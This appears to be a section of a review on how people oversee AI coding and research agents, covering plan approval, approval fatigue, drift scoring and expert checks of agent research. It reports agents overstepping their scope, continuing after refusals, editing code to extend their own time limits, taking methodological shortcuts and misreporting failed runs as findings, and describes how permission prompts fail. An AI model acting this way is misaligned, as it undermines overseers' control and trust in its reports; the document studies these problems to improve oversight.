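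Access limits don't ensure that an agent stays within its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. A plan that named the project would have made the intended scope explicit, though it might not have stopped the agent. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach still complied with the refusals.

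Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of the rules to ask for their approval, and when the agent overreached, a person had usually approved the action. Writing rules in advance does little good if the rules only ask for approval and the person gives it carelessly.

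### Comparing the code with the developer's intent

Usage records can show what people do without relying on what they say they do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that helps engineers review AI-written code changes. Two of ARCTIC's signals compare what the developer wanted with what the agent produced.

The intent signal is a model's summary of why the developer wanted the change. If the diff adds a five-second timeout to a request, the intent might be to stop the application from hanging when the other system doesn't answer. The model infers this from the developer's conversation with the agent, the description of the change, linked documents and the agent's plan, if there is one. It doesn't see the code, because an intent inferred from the code would always match it.

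The drift signal measures how far the code departs from that intent. A second model, which is given the code but not the conversation, describes in ordinary language what the diff does. Another model compares this description with the intent and gives a score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100. The score rises if the agent ignored part of the request or made risky changes nobody asked for. It doesn't rise for useful additions, such as adding a missing check for empty values.

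The model's scores differed from human scores by an average of about 10 points across 118 changes. The model and the human scorers chose the same category, out of five, for 64.4% of the changes. It was good at recognising perfect alignment and major drift, but poor at telling moderate drift from significant drift.

ARCTIC measures drift against an inferred purpose, which may differ from the steps in the approved plan. If the conversation and the plan contain a mistake, the inferred purpose may contain it too. For example, if the plan for the learning-rate experiment mistakenly called for tuning only the new schedule, code that did so would match the plan and could get a low drift score.

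Meta introduced ARCTIC gradually in spring 2026. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated (90.2%). Maddila and colleagues also compared successive versions of 193 changes whose earlier version had a drift score above 25. The score fell by an average of 11.82 points between versions. Part of this fall may not be real improvement, because changes selected for a high score on an imprecise measure tend to score lower the next time.

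Authors who saw the score reduced drift by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. The two groups weren't randomly assigned. Authors saw the score only if they used the new interface, and engineers who try new review tools may also revise their work more carefully. The statistical evidence is also borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

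ARCTIC also let some authors review and release their own changes without waiting for a colleague. Meta had attributed no defects to these changes, but engineers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The higher rate matters because the system was supposed to select changes that were safe to release this way. However, reversals were rare, so a few extra ones could explain the gap if the total number of changes was small.

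### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

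Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since people who approve every action can object at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. But not every interruption is oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start, because people who disliked the agent would have stopped before their 750th session.

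The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which gives the user some of the benefits of approving a plan without a separate planning stage. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code's planning mode may have affected these figures and that a model classified the data.

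Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve once they have seen many requests. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described this fatigue. One found reading each request exhausting. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

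Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many, and the approval rate alone doesn't establish fatigue. A better test of fatigue would include prompts that users should refuse.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

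The decline is consistent with fatigue, but 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They might have read more carefully at home, since they had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent repetition would be useful. In a blog post about the announcement, Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

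### Accounts compared with records

The surveys and the records cover different people, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Behaviour | What people said | What records or tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading permission requests | 47.7% read them carefully; 33.6% skim; 20.6% approve by default | 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command |
| Becoming less careful | 33.6% had become less careful over time | Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% within a session |
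| Interrupting the agent | 69.2% do so | Users interrupted in 5% to 9% of turns |
| Letting the agent run | 40.2% do so with little monitoring | Approval was fully automatic in 20% to over 40% of sessions |

The largest gap between what people report and what they do is in how they read requests. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents believed they read requests carefully, yet few testers noticed a request they should have refused. People may read less carefully than they think, or they may read a command without recognising the danger. The test doesn't show which explanation is right. Fewer prompts might help in the first case, but in the second people need a clearer explanation of what the command does.

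The figures on interruptions are more consistent than they look, because most people can truthfully say they interrupt their agents even though agents finish most turns uninterrupted. If a user interrupts 9% of turns, independently of one another, the chance of at least one interruption in a ten-turn session is about 61%.

### Do people tire of plans too?

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. The plan figure fits those from early March, which ranged from 20% to 50% depending on the plan's length.

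But the difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough reason to reject it. If a plan had 16 separate choices and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a permission request, she would reject about 39% of plans. Users may also send a plan back because they thought of something to add. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections corrected a real mistake, or how often users edited a plan before accepting it.

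The evidence for approval fatigue therefore concerns prompts for single actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They cite repeated prompts as one cause and the developers' reliance on plans and passing tests as a sign of the problem. But those developers' habit differs from approval fatigue, because they put real effort into the plan and then read less of the work that followed.

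People might still start to accept plans as routinely as they accept permission prompts if an employer required an approved plan for every small change. A developer may now see dozens of prompts in a day but only a few plans, and many of the people who see plans have chosen to use a planning mode. The 39% is an average over all users, so it can't show whether people's attention to plans declines with practice. He and colleagues found misplaced trust even in a short experiment, so people can also judge poorly without being fatigued.

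## Studies of research plans and research results

When an agent tries to fix a bug, a bad result usually means something went wrong in the process. In research, an agent can carry out a good plan perfectly and still find that the idea doesn't work. A faulty method can also make a useless idea look like an improvement. A reviewer therefore learns less from a promising plan or a good result than in ordinary software work.

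A hypothetical example shows why pleasing results need checking most. Suppose that an agent tests 100 ideas for improving a model, and 10 of them work. It uses a faulty method in 20 of the tests, and half of those show an improvement whether or not the idea works. The other 80 tests always give the right answer, so 8 of them show an improvement if the good ideas are spread evenly across all the tests. Faulty methods then produce 10 of the 18 apparent improvements and 10 of the 82 disappointing results. A researcher who looks for mistakes only when a result disappoints her will check 82 tests to find 10 faulty ones, and will miss the 10 among the 18 apparent improvements.

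### Scores before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how experts' opinions of research ideas changed after researchers tried them. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a study of language models, within topics the researcher preferred. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and then each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

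Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the written ideas. A new group of 58 experts now scored the papers and the code, without knowing which ideas had come from the agent. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after the experiments | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
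| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on each measure, significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Stricter reviewing can't explain the whole drop, because the human ideas kept their scores on three of the four measures.

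The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ones, but this difference is uncertain. It was statistically significant on some measures when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but on none when they counted each project once. Counting each project once is safer, because four or five reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

Much of the change came from experimental results, which no proposal could contain. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a successful experiment would make a solid paper, but that the method might be ineffective. Nearly all reviewers of the finished projects considered how well the method had performed, and several of the AI ideas had improved little on simple alternatives.

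Reviewers of the finished work also objected to missing baselines, missing analysis and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these weaknesses were probably already in the proposals. The researchers made only 10 changes to baselines across all 43 projects, so an inadequate comparison in a finished paper had often come straight from the proposal. Reviewers could have found such a flaw before the run, as with the untuned baseline in the learning-rate example.

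Some proposals were attractive because they promised work that nobody ended up doing. One AI idea called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which excited the proposal's reviewers. The researcher who carried it out had a language model do the rating instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised this. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Removing the six didn't change the main findings, but they suggest that it is useful to ask who will do each step and what it will cost before approving a research plan.

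Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is discouraging for anyone choosing between proposals. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Reading plans for 100-hour projects saves time only if the reader can tell bad plans from good ones better than chance. An overall impression seems to be a poor way to do this. Checking the baselines, the measures and the budget one by one might work better, though Si and colleagues didn't test that.

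All the ideas were about prompting, meaning new ways to word or arrange a model's instructions, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Reviewers also only scored the ideas and did not approve or edit plans. A supervisor who can add a baseline to a weak proposal may get more from reading it than a reviewer who can only score it.

### Planning a few steps at a time

If people judge whole proposals badly, they could approve smaller parts at a time. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document editor built for this. A researcher highlights a question in her project notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it from the scientific literature. She picks one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She can then run the steps one at a time and correct each output, for instance by removing an irrelevant paper, before the next step uses it.

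Sixteen researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Each brought two open questions from their own projects and spent about 25 minutes on each, one with Cocoa and one with the chat. Feng and colleagues coded the recordings to see how people spent that time:

| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
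| Correcting output or, in Cocoa, doing a step themselves | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Planning, or asking for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |

With Cocoa, people read less passively and changed more of what they read. Both differences were significant, but the difference in planning time was not. People also found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about as easy to use.

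Researchers didn't find Cocoa's output more useful or insightful than the other system's. The median rating was 3.5 for both, and nobody independently judged the quality of the answers. The study therefore shows that researchers had more control with Cocoa, but not whether their research was better.

Participants accepted most of what the agent proposed. Of the 86 steps they completed, they edited 28 (32.6%) and reassigned 15 (17.4%). Some steps may have been both edited and reassigned, so between half and two thirds had neither change. Participants also added 12 steps and deleted 4. On average, they removed 2.1 of the 12.9 items that each step produced. Accepting these steps carries little risk, because a badly worded search step produces a poor list of papers that the researcher can fix a minute later.

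Participants often changed the rest of the plan after seeing early results. One reran a paper search to cover the journals and conferences they preferred, then revised the later steps. Another read the agent's summaries and added a step asking what to pursue next. Two checked the list of papers before letting the agent continue, and one explained that correcting it later would mean paying to run the following steps again. Others ran all the steps at once because they could start reading while the agent worked and go back if something was wrong. Going back would cost much more in the learning-rate experiment, because it would mean retraining the models.

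Seven participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they lacked time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, running experiments and deciding on strategy. One participant often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea and nobody had done it before.

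How much people wanted to plan also depended on the task. They liked having a full plan for a literature review, where the steps are predictable. For brainstorming, a few preferred to choose one step at a time because they couldn't know what came next until they had seen the previous result. Most experiments probably fall between the two. A researcher can decide what to compare before the first run, but she may need the results of that run to choose the next one.

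Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't show which feature made Cocoa easier to steer, because the chat window had neither an editable plan nor steps that could be run separately. Their agent ran on GPT-4o and couldn't execute code, so it ran no experiments.

Schmidgall and colleagues found that a system designed to automate whole research projects produced better work when people took part at every stage. Their finding doesn't show which stage mattered. To find out, someone would have to let an agent run the same studies while different people reviewed only the plan, only the early results or only the finished paper. No such experiment seems to exist.

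### A correct number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe scientists who did find out how an agent had reached its results. They observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine analyses. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study with 17 developers, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.)

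In one test, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to compare speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, but the team examined its method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

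Suppose, for example, that the light slows three flies by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second. The average is 5, and an agent that used only the second fly would also report 5. If the third fly had slowed by 14, the average would be 7, but the agent would still report 5. A reviewer who compares the final number with a known answer will sometimes pass this method, and in new research there is no known answer.

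Reading a plan first might have helped, since the missing step takes only a few words to write, but only if the agent had already decided on its shortcut by then.

The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. The agent has to label each video frame by whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground or swinging through the air. It calculates the leg's speed from its position, smooths out the noise, applies a cutoff and keeps only the periods when the fly is walking. Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB starts from 1, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

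He did have a quick check for larger mistakes. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two should show lines that rise and fall in turn. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong and there is no point in looking at the labels. Passi and Singh give this as an example of monitoring, although the researcher was looking at a plot and not at a live display. It would make a good checkpoint because an agent could stop there and a biologist could judge the plot in seconds, though it wouldn't catch the one-frame shift.

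What the scientists could see and change depended on the stage:

| Stage | What they could see | What they could control or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The task and the data | The prompt, including how much of the method to spell out |
| During the run | Little, because the team didn't watch continuously | Little, for the same reason |
| After the run | Output files, plots, logs and traces | Whether to accept the result, and what to change before another run |

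The team disagreed about how much of the method to specify in the prompt. A sparse prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a detailed one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but used more tokens, which cost more money. The scientists also worried that a detailed prompt would spoil their test by supplying reasoning the agent was meant to do itself. Someone who only wants a correct analysis needn't worry about that, but still has to spend time writing the method down.

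Reviewing an agent's work afterward also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The exchange was around nine times as long as the median Claude Code plan.

The report also describes a 2024 case from Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate whole research projects. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Reviewers could have noticed this by reading the code changes, but might have missed it if they read only the resulting paper.

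These are a few chosen cases, and most come from one laboratory, so we can't tell from them how often agents reach right answers by wrong methods. But they show that the reviewer needs to know the field. Any programmer could read the code that selected one fly, but would need to know why biologists measure several flies to object to it.

### What experts found in finished research

Expert graders find different faults when they start from the finished work. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that a human employee's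 work would have to meet.

The work was less useful than a score of 65% suggests, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

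In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It misread these failures and presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading the plan could have questioned the limit if she knew how many tokens such models need. But the problem was much easier to notice in the results, because an experienced researcher will suspect the setup when so many runs return nothing. In the fly experiment, by contrast, the number was right and the method wrong, so a reviewer could find the error only by checking the method.

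*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round of tests with six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

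These faults would become visible at different times. A reader who knows the literature could recognise a reused idea in the plan. The agent's settling for its first attempt would show in the trace but not in the plan. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model make the final judgment on its own research.

Epoch also tested agents on a complete research project with a measurable goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents worked independently, so the test can't show whether a person reading their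 plans would have improved the outcome.

### When journals review the plan first

Scientists had to guard against the appeal of pleasing results long before they had AI agents. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they see any data. Si and colleagues preregistered their study, predicting that human and AI ideas would receive different scores after the experiments. Because the prediction was on record, they had to report that they couldn't confirm it.

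In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they have any results. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, so the decision doesn't depend on whether anyone likes them. The reviewers also read the finished paper, mainly to check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data.

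Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, but even among the 30 original ones the share was only 50%.

The large gap suggests that ordinary journals leave out many disappointing results or that researchers rework them until they look better. But nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, which would lower the share of positive results even if researchers were equally honest in both formats. The comparison also doesn't show whether the registered reports reached correct conclusions more often.

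Researchers don't always follow the plans they publish. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two had no departures. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The departures mainly concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. Some were probably sensible, like those of the coding agents that scored low on plan compliance because they ran useful extra tests. But a reader who trusted the published plan would not have known about the departures.

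The comparison with agents has limits. Registered reports remove the temptation to favor exciting results, which benefit both authors and journals. A person supervising an agent may be just as eager for her idea to work, but approving a plan doesn't commit her to accepting the results. Journals also have several experts examine a plan over weeks or months, while an agent's user may spend a few minutes on one. And an agent can run an experiment many times before writing its plan, which would defeat the purpose of fixing the analysis in advance.

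Claesen and colleagues had to compare each paper with its plan by hand, and they could see only what the researchers had written down. Agents have an advantage here because an agent's complete trace would also include any runs from before the plan. Our researcher could also follow the journals' order of work by writing down, before the runs start, how many fewer training steps would count as an improvement, and by deciding then to check the baseline's settings in the logs even if the new schedule performs better.
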